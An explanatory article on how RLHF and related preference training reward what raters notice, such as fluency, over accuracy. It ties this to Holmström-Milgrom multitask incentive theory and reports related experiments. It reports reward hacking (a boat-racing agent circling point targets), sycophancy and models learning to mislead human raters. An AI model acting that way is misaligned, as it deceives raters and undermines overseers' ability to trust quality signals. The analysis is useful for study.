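# How rewarding measurable qualities of model outputs crowds out unmeasured ones

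## How ratings become a training reward

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare the model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind the raters prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT. Raters notice some qualities of an answer more easily than others. They can see at a glance that an answer is fluent, but may need an hour with a textbook to find a factual error. Employers face a similar problem with jobs they can only partly measure. The economists Holmström and Milgrom developed a theory of this problem, in which paying for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. How far the theory applies to language models is still debated.

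A patient on the telemedicine site HealthTap asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor's reply began with "No" and explained, rather bluntly, that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, wrote one smooth sentence saying the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 96 lay people rate answers like these without knowing who wrote them. The participants accepted as valid 87% of the GPT-3 answers that physicians had marked as low in accuracy, and 81% of the doctors' answers, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the GPT-3 answers easier to understand, and chance could not explain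 that difference.

Those people rated answers one at a time. Now suppose a rater sees both emphysema answers together and has a few minutes to pick one, without looking anything up. Real raters have worked under similar conditions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told the crowdworkers who trained an early Anthropic model that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing dead web links. In one experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), raters had instructions not to consult outside sources. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick the GPT-3 sentence, a made-up figure that keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

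### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for most later work. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labellers had written. Then they had the labellers rank between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and broke each ranking into pairs. These pairs record very little of the labellers' thinking. Bai and colleagues let workers record how strongly they preferred an answer, but used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted all the remaining comparisons equally. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the one it was compared with.

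The next step is to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ have scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

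If the scores differ by 1, the formula predicts that the higher-scored answer gets 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, of the votes. Fitting uses the formula in reverse, so 73 votes out of 100 imply a gap of ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The smooth sentence about lung surgery therefore scores about one point above the doctor's "No". Only the gap is meaningful, because adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the predictions.

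This procedure doesn't record why the 73 raters chose as they did. The reward model is trained to predict their choices from any feature of the text that helps, and it then scores answers no rater saw. Bai and colleagues compared two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing. The other was detailed and well written, but it wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, the number a candidate needs to win (there are 538). Their reward model scored the wrong answer far higher. Researchers had written both answers by hand, whereas the reward model had trained only on machine-written ones, so unfamiliar text may explain part of the failure. Still, in each of its three most confident mistakes on that test, the model scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

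### From a score to a changed model

The language model then trains to earn high scores, at a price for drifting. The price is there because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it was fitted on, and because an unrestrained model can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability under the reference model, the version from before this stage. Training tries to maximise

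$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price.

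This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to practical use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side above, plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals the right-hand side. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible answer, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones.

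Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer in the emphysema pair, and consider only those two answers. With β = 1, the optimum gives the smooth answer 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β = 10 the share is 52%, so the ratings have little effect. With β = 0.5 it is 88%, and with β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to one. With a small β, then, the optimal model almost always gives the answer most raters preferred, even when the raters were divided. Published runs do use small values. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets the coefficient at 0.04, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.02. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note, so a β means little without the scale of its reward model. A real run also stops well before the mathematical optimum.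 Still, for a given reward model, a smaller β moves the optimum further toward the answer most raters preferred.

Too much training against a reward model leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising but the answers get worse. To look for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model on each half, trained against one and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This is a good test for quirks of a particular reward model, but a much weaker one for mistakes that the raters share, because those mistakes appear in both halves of the data.

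### Other routes from the same judgements

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal model $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. When this is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. The resulting formula expresses the raters' choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Developers can fit it directly to the comparisons, so the 73 votes change the model without first being turned into a score. In theory the two methods produce the same model, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this depends on an implicit assumption. With either method, the comparisons are the only evidence of what a good answer is.

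AI raters can replace people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, a language model reads a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, and gives the rule of thumb that AI data is less noisy than human data but more biased. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a more consistent bias produces a larger reward gap. If an AI rater shares the human crowd's preference for smooth sentences but picks the smoother answer 98 times in 100, the fitted gap is 3.9 points, compared with 1 for the crowd. Collecting more labels from the same AI rater will not shrink that gap.

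Developers can also change what gets judged. A rubric lists criteria for each prompt, which may include particular facts the response should contain. In mathematics or programming, an automated checker can often test the answer. Both methods reward accuracy on the questions they cover. Many chatbot requests have no such checker, and for those the reward still depends on what a rater notices.

### Neglect and crowding out

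A quality of an answer is measured if it affects the reward and unmeasured otherwise. Many qualities, usually including accuracy, are only partly measured. Raters catch some errors, but according to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) they underestimate the number, and more so when the answer sounds assertive. An answer's true value is how the designer would judge it if every quality were visible. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes true value from the judgment of a rater short of time, and that judgment from the reward model's imitation of it. Training the reward model on more comparisons helps it imitate the rater's judgment but doesn't bring that judgment closer to true value.

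What happens to an unmeasured quality? The closed-form optimum gives a surprisingly definite answer. All answers with the same reward get multiplied by the same factor, so among them the trained model keeps the reference model's proportions. An unmeasured quality can therefore move only if it goes together with something measured. Suppose raters reward polish alone, by one point, that half of the reference model's answers are polished, that half are right, and that β = 0.5. Training raises the polished share to 88%. The share of right answers depends on how polish and accuracy went together beforehand:

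| Right answers among polished ones, before | Right answers among plain ones, before | Right answers overall, before | Right answers overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 42% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 58% |

When polish and accuracy are unrelated, accuracy stays at 50%. This is neglect, because accuracy is no worse than before but would have reached 88% if it had also earned a point. When polished answers are more often wrong, accuracy falls to 42%. This is crowding out, in which a quality ends up lower than before because something else earned the reward. Economists would call polish and accuracy substitutes in this case, and complements when polished answers are more often right. When they are complements, accuracy improves without being rewarded, though less than it would have if rewarded.

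Evidence that training neglects a quality is not evidence that it crowds that quality out, though people often confuse the two. When Wen and colleagues trained models on question-answering and programming tasks, human approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The raters were being misled, but correctness was neglected rather than crowded out. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained, however, did worse than the original GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they call an "alignment tax". The formula above does not predict this loss, because it treats each prompt separately and the raters had not judged these tests. The loss more likely arose because the network uses the same weights for everything. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in removed much of the loss.

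Measuring crowding out also requires a baseline. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 25% on average over the whole of training. Most of that fall came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before the training used any preferences. A claim about the effect of rewards should therefore compare the final model with the reference model, which has already been through this fine-tuning. Comparing it with the raw model makes the evidence that rewarding preferences harms truthfulness look much stronger than it is.

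### Two views of the distortion

On one view, any partial reward causes distortion, because raters will never see everything that matters and strong optimisation will eventually degrade whatever the reward leaves out. On the other view, the distortion is an ordinary engineering error. It comes from the biases of particular raters, and better data, better-equipped raters or a corrected reward model can remove it. Someone can hold parts of both views. Lambert, for example, calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, and elsewhere in the same book describes biases towards long or heavily formatted answers as "easier to detect and mitigate" than others.

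The two views differ on factual questions. The first requires qualities to be substitutes often enough, as in the second row of the table; if they are mostly complements, partial rewards cause little beyond neglect. The second requires that raters can recognise accuracy if given more time or better tools, at a cost somebody will pay. The best-studied cases are length bias (favouring longer answers beyond what their content merits) and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), and it matters how much of each comes from the raters and how much from the reward model's imitation of them. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising one bias can push the model towards another. If that is the usual result, fixing biases one at a time may never finish. If partial rewards are the problem, weakening them should help, and the obvious way to do that is to use a larger β, although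 this also limits what the model learns from the ratings that were right.

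## The economic model of measured and unmeasured work

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and do less to teach curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had given her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when the opponents would be right and a flat salary would be better than a bonus for the part of the job that a test can measure.

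They also wanted to explain why real employment contracts contain much less performance pay than economists' models predict, even in jobs where good measures of output exist. Those models usually treated pay as a compromise between motivating people and limiting their exposure to risk.

### The teacher's choice

A teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking. The effort has a private cost $C(t_1,t_2)$ in tiredness, boredom and lost time, and it brings the school a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$. The school can't observe either effort, only a test score $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where ε is random noise with variance σ². Effort on higher-order thinking doesn't affect the score. The school pays a fixed salary plus α for each point of the score, so α = 0 means a flat salary.

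A bonus tied to a noisy score makes the teacher's income uncertain. If $r$ measures how much the teacher dislikes risk, the teacher would give up ½rα²σ² to be rid of that uncertainty. What the school and the teacher gain between them is therefore

$$S = B(t_1,t_2) - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha^2 \sigma^2.$$

The fixed salary does not affect $S$, because it only moves money from one side to the other. The best contract maximizes $S$, given that the teacher will choose whatever efforts suit them best.

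Two of the model's assumptions need defence. The first is that pay rises linearly with the score. In an earlier paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown that linear pay is the best scheme when workers can adjust their effort continuously as results come in. They think this suits piece rates and commissions paid over a month or a year, and they acknowledge applying it more widely. The second is that a teacher does some of both kinds of teaching without any bonus. Economists who model a single task usually ignore this unpaid effort, which does no harm. With two tasks it matters a great deal, because a bonus on one task can reduce the unpaid effort on the other.

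### The best bonus

Write $C_1$ for the cost of a little more $t_1$, and $C_2$ for the cost of a little more $t_2$. The teacher adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. Basic skills earn α per unit and higher-order thinking earns nothing, so

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0.$$

Three more quantities describe how these costs change. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. $C_{12}$ is the rate at which one task gets harder as the teacher does more of the other.

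Suppose the school raises α slightly. The condition $C_2 = 0$ must still hold after the teacher has adjusted, which requires $C_{12}\,dt_1 + C_{22}\,dt_2 = 0$, or

$$dt_2 = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}\,dt_1.$$

Because $C_{22}$ is positive, the sign of $C_{12}$ determines how a bigger bonus affects the unmeasured task. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. An hour of drilling leaves the teacher with less energy for discussion, so a bigger bonus reduces $t_2$. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complements. For example, preparing one kind of lesson might make the other easier to prepare, in which case a bigger bonus raises $t_2$ even though it pays nothing for the unmeasured task.

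The condition $C_1 = \alpha$ gives the size of the response. Substituting for $dt_2$ shows that one more unit of $t_1$ requires α to rise by $C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}$. That one unit brings the school $B_1$ (the extra benefit from basic skills) and costs the teacher α. It also changes $t_2$ by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$, and each unit of $t_2$ is worth $B_2$. Lastly, the steeper pay scheme adds some risk. At the best slope these gains and losses cancel:

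$$B_1 - \alpha - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}} = r\sigma^2\alpha\left(C_{11} - \frac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right).$$

Solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best slope, which they write as α₁ because it applies to task 1:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator discounts for risk, and it grows with the noise in the score and the teacher's dislike of uncertainty. An older model with one task would include the discount for risk but would not subtract any displaced work.

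The formula includes an interaction between the two tasks only in the teacher's costs, through $C_{12}$. Basic skills and higher-order thinking might be worth more together than apart, but this would affect the formula only by changing $B_1$ and $B_2$. Applying the economic model to a language model therefore requires finding a counterpart to $C_{12}$ in a system that doesn't get tired.

### A worked example

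Let the benefit be $t_1 + t_2$, so that the school values both kinds of teaching equally, and let the score be free of noise. Let the cost be

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + 0.5\,t_1 t_2 - (t_1 + t_2).$$

The last term makes the first few units of work pleasant. The middle term makes the tasks substitutes. Here $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$ and $C_{12} = 0.5$, so the teacher's two conditions give $t_1 = (0.5 + \alpha)/0.75$ and $t_2 = 1 - 0.5\,t_1$.

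| Slope α | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Benefit to the school | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With one task and no noise, the school should pay a bonus equal to the value of a unit of teaching, which is 1. In this example, that bonus eliminates the teaching of higher-order thinking and produces no more surplus than paying no bonus. The formula gives a bonus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

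Even the best bonus halves the teacher's effort on higher-order thinking. This is crowding out, but the school is still right to pay the bonus. Crowding out therefore doesn't prove that a reward was a mistake; that depends on what the lost quality was worth. If the school could measure both tasks and paid 1 for each, the teacher would put an effort of 1.33 into each and the surplus would be 2.67.

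Changing only the interaction term changes the advice:

| How the tasks interact | $C_{12}$ | Best slope | Efforts with no bonus | Efforts with the best bonus | Surplus, no bonus to best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 2.00 to 2.17 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 3.00 to 3.50 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 6.00 to 7.50 |

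The surpluses can be compared along a row but not down the column, because each row has a different cost function. When the tasks are independent, the school can ignore the unmeasured one when setting the bonus. Higher-order thinking is then only neglected, staying at 1, although it would have reached 2 if the school could have paid for it. When the tasks are complements, the school should pay more for basic skills than they are worth, because each extra unit also raises higher-order thinking by half a unit.

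The relative value of the tasks matters as much as their interaction. If the tasks are substitutes and higher-order thinking is worth 3 per unit rather than 1, the numerator becomes 1 − 1.5, and the best slope is −0.5. Taken literally, this means the school should cut teachers' pay as scores rise. But teachers could avoid the cut by getting pupils to do badly on purpose, and if they can always lower a score with no loss to themselves, the school's best option is a flat salary. More accurate testing of basic skills wouldn't change this. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a flat salary can be best even when the score measures those skills perfectly.

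### When a fixed wage is best

Anyone who has had a kitchen rebuilt knows that builders run late. A bonus for finishing on time would be easy to write into the contract, and commercial builders often work under such clauses, but home remodelling contracts seldom include one. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this by the things a homeowner can't easily measure, such as attention to detail, courtesy and helpful advice. Commercial work is more standardised, so its buyers can specify and check the quality. (They mention a rival explanation too: homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would give the builder an excuse for missing the deadline.)

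Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which any bonus for punctuality makes things worse. Let $t_1$ now be effort on finishing in time and $t_2$ be effort on the unmeasured qualities. The proposition assumes that:

- the builder's cost depends only on total effort, $t_1 + t_2$, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other;
- the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, however punctual it is;
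- the builder is willing to put in some total effort $T$ without a bonus.

Under a fixed wage, the builder works $T$, the total effort at which the builder's cost $C$ is lowest, and doesn't mind how the homeowner wants it divided. The homeowner asks for the most valuable split, and the surplus is the value of that split minus $C(T)$. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder puts all the hours into punctuality, because the cost depends only on total hours and only those hours earn the bonus. The unmeasured work drops to zero and the job becomes worthless. The builder's cost is still at least $C(T)$, so the surplus can't exceed $-C(T)$, which is less than under the fixed wage. A penalty for punctuality is no better than a fixed wage, because it would push all the builder's effort into the unmeasured work, and the homeowner could have asked for that split without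 a penalty. The proof holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

Even a small bonus can sharply reduce the surplus. Suppose a worker's efforts on two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, have a cost of $\frac{1}{2}(t_1 + t_2)^2 - (t_1 + t_2)$ and the job is worth $t_1 \times t_2$. Under a fixed wage, the worker puts 0.5 into each task and the surplus is 0.75. A bonus of only 0.01 per unit of punctuality cuts the surplus to about 0.50.

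This result depends on all three assumptions, so it is easy to misapply. If the tasks are imperfect substitutes, as in the teacher's cost function, a small bonus shifts only a little effort, and the best slope is 0.14 rather than zero when the job is still worth $t_1 \times t_2$. If the tasks are perfect substitutes but the job is worth $t_1 + t_2$, the unmeasured work is useful but dispensable. A slope of 1 then produces a surplus of 2, against 1.5 under a fixed wage, and the employer does best by giving up on the unmeasured work. If the other two assumptions hold but the builder won't do any unpaid work, no contract is worth signing, because the fixed wage buys nothing and the bonus buys only punctuality, which is worthless on its own.

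A weaker claim holds outside these conditions. When tasks compete for a worker's attention, the harder it is to measure one of them, the smaller the bonus should be on the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom list the assumption of equal substitutes as a caveat because it leaves out complementary tasks.

### Remedies other than lower pay for results

An employer who can't reward a task can still make the competing tasks less tempting. For example, many offices forbid personal phone calls, partly because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2% of the working day. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of such rules, the employer should ban a private activity when the time a worker would spend on it would produce more value if spent on the employer's work. An activity that is worth more per hour than others may still deserve a ban if people tend to spend far too long on it.

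The need to ban personal business also depends on the bonus. A salesperson on commission already has a reason to get back to work, so the employer can allow more personal business. A bureaucrat on a fixed salary lacks that incentive, so in the model the employer imposes more rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigidity of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

Employers can also split the job. Suppose two workers have the perfect-substitute costs from the builder example, and the value of the job is the total effort on the measured task times the total effort on the unmeasured one. If both workers do some of each task on fixed wages, each worker puts in 1, each task gets 1, and the surplus is 2. If one worker instead does only the measured task with a slope of 1, and the other does only the unmeasured task on a fixed wage, the first puts in 2, the second still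 puts in 1, and the surplus rises to 2.5. The bonus does no harm because the worker who gets it has no unmeasured task to neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version with many small tasks. Even when the two workers are identical, the best arrangement gives one of them the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and less work.

They also say that this model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". A factory can't have one person work quickly while another takes care over the same piece. The same difficulty arises whenever a single product has both measured and unmeasured qualities, such as the fluency and accuracy of an answer.

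A third possibility is to let the worker own whatever the employer can't measure, as fast-food chains do with franchises. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant to raise this month's sales loses part of its future value, but a salaried manager doesn't. The company therefore gives the manager a low-powered incentive, meaning pay that depends weakly or not at all on measured performance.

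Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence for this part of the theory is suggestive at best. They cite research on electronics companies, which sell through their own employees in some districts and through independent agents in others. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a company would use its own employees. That fits the ownership explanation, since customers' goodwill is an asset someone has to look after. But they note that it fits their account of banned activities equally well, because a company can more easily stop its own employees from selling other firms' products.

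### Measures that track value imperfectly

A bonus can misdirect effort even when a job has only one task. George Baker showed this in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), with a worker who doesn't mind risk and who learns something about the circumstances before deciding how hard to work. In given circumstances, a unit of effort adds $v$ to the employer's true value and $p$ to the performance measure. If effort $e$ costs the worker ½e², the worker chooses $e = \alpha p$, and the slope with the largest expected surplus is

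$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[vp]}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}.$$

A salesperson, for example, might have two equally common kinds of day. On the first kind, customers are considering a new purchase, and each unit of effort adds 1 to recorded sales and 1 to the firm's value. On the second, effort only persuades customers to order early what they would have bought next month anyway, and each unit adds 2 to recorded sales and nothing to the firm's value. The formula gives a slope of 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The salesperson then works twice as hard on the days when effort adds no value, and the expected surplus is 0.05, compared with 0.25 if the firm could tell the days apart. If the firm paid the full 1 per unit of recorded sales, the expected surplus would be −0.75.

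Baker's formula depends on how effort changes the measure and the value to the employer, not on whether the two usually move together. Recorded sales might follow the firm's fortunes closely from year to year, because both rise in good times, and still be a poor basis for a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that the two theories are closely related. A worker who chooses a different effort for each situation is in effect choosing among several tasks, and an employer who can't tell the situations apart is in the same position as one who can't measure the tasks separately.

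### Tests on people

For two decades, there was little evidence that people behave this way. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reviewed that evidence and found mixed results and mostly small effects. Experiments in Kenya and India tested the original example by paying teachers for their students' performance. Students improved on what the bonus covered, and although teachers may have neglected the rest, students did no worse on it.

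One likely reason is that in many of these settings the boss could see the unrewarded work. In a well-known case, an American firm paid its workers for each car windscreen they installed, but they had to redo faulty installations at their own expense. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for jobs in which managers couldn't connect bad work to the person who did it. They found five factories in Fujian, China, where 126 workers packed GPS accessories and assembled alarms and clock parts. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of it, and kept no record of who had made the inspected items.

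The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. After some hours of normal work, half received a letter offering a bonus for fast work that day, and the other half received a letter that only thanked them for working hard. The groups then swapped. In one factory the bonus was 0.2 yuan for every clock part beyond 700 in an hour. Inspectors secretly checked all the output, sometimes after the workers had gone home.

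Compared with the thank-you letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The second figure probably overstates the drop in quality. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, and because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number made no difference to the result. The plain averages show a smaller increase, from 1.23% of possible defects to 1.63%, which is a rise of about a third and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

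The effect was also confined to some of the workers:

| Workers' normal pay | Change in output, bonus against thank-you letter | Defect rate with thank-you letter | Defect rate with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | 0.123% | 0.125% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the workers on piece rates were already close to their top speed. If so, they hardly responded to the bonus, and there was little chance to see a trade-off. According to the model, a piece rate has already lowered quality before any bonus is offered, and an experiment that starts from there can't detect that loss. The result is therefore not evidence that piece rates protect quality. Neither are these workers' low defect rates, because they were doing different jobs from the workers on hourly wages.

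If each defect counts as one lost unit, the bonus was worthwhile, because output rose by more than enough to make up for the extra defects. As with the school that pays a slope of 0.5, there was some crowding out but a net gain. However, a burglar alarm that fails in use may cost much more than one that was never made.

The thank-you letter raised output by about 9% over normal working hours, and the regressions found no accompanying rise in defects. So these workers could speed up without getting careless. They traded quality for quantity when they were paid for quantity, which is good evidence that the incentive, and not simply the faster pace, was the cause.

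In a more recent experiment, reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) kept the pay the same and changed the judge. They hired 208 Americans online to write captions for 20 photographs. A caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30% for being interesting, effortful and accurate. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and others that a graduate student would. ChatGPT and the students both graded every caption, but only the promised judge's grades counted towards the bonus.

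People who expected an AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229 (27.8% of a standard deviation), and spent less time on them, 85 seconds against 94. Among captions of the same length, theirs got lower grades, by between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation depending on who graded and how.

Without the adjustment for length, the two judges disagree. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who expected ChatGPT, 6.05 out of 9 against 6.32, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher grades, 5.07 against 4.97. The students' grades rose by about a point for every 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters these people wrote should have raised their grades by about 0.22 points, but their grades were only 0.10 higher. Whether their work was worse therefore depends on whether the extra length had any value in itself, and grades can't show that if the grader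 simply likes long captions.

People who expected to be judged by AI pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, about twice the rate of the others, which suggests they had more help from chatbots and similar tools. The graduate students liked the captions with pasted text. When Almog and colleagues compared pasted captions only with pasted ones and typed only with typed, the students no longer preferred the AI-judged group's captions, but ChatGPT still graded that group lower.

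This isn't a direct test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Both groups had the same criteria and the same bonus, so any difference in how well their work could be measured was one the participants imagined. They may have guessed that an AI judge would reward length and miss carelessness. The judge may also have affected how much they cared. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, people with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and people with an AI judge averaged 4.09. In the model, that would be a change in how much effort people are willing to make without a bonus, which is the only effort they put into anything the bonus doesn't cover.

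## The case that partial rewards always distort

OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers should expect such failures because a reward is like a contract. Lawyers and economists accept that no contract covers everything, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce a term that nobody can check. Designers of AI systems face similar limits, so faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

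Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. If a mover's contract pays per box and doesn't mention a vase in the way, the mover still walks around the vase to avoid a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A language model is probably somewhere in between, since it has learned from a great deal of writing about law and custom before any rater sees its answers, and the KL penalty keeps it near that starting point.

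Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the advice of the 1991 multitask model to AI. Even a robot fetching coffee has two tasks, because it must also avoid hurting people in the break room. A designer can reward a self-driving car for a quick trip without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward the courtesy that keeps traffic flowing. They suggest rewarding speed less than the designer could, and sometimes not rewarding a measurable task at all.

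The advice suits speed and courtesy, which are probably substitutes, since a car that lets others merge arrives later. It would be wrong for complements, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer no model of their own that a designer could use to determine which case applies. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as "mostly a conceptual framework", and according to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), its implications for language models remain underexplored.

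### When the reward omits some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a formal model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The world has $L$ attributes, and a person's true value $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The designer gives a machine a proxy for $U$ that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, and the machine changes the world to maximize that proxy.

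Their Theorem 1 shows that if the machine eventually settles on one state, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the score, so the machine could not yet have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since a sensible designer might also give up an attribute that is worth very little.

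In their example, a website recommends content and its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. With every floor at zero, the results are:

| Attributes in the proxy, equally weighted | Where the attributes end up | True value |
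|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 each | 20 |
| Three | 5.77 each, and one at 0 | 17.3 |
| Two | 7.07 each, and two at 0 | 14.1 |
| One | 10, and three at 0 | 10 |

The site's starting point determines whether a two-attribute proxy does harm. If all four attributes started at 3, true value rises from 12 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being fall to zero. If they started at 4, true value falls from 16 to 14.1.

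Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for much larger losses. When the condition holds, optimising any proxy of this kind pushes true value to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is that, for every level $u$ of true value, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$.

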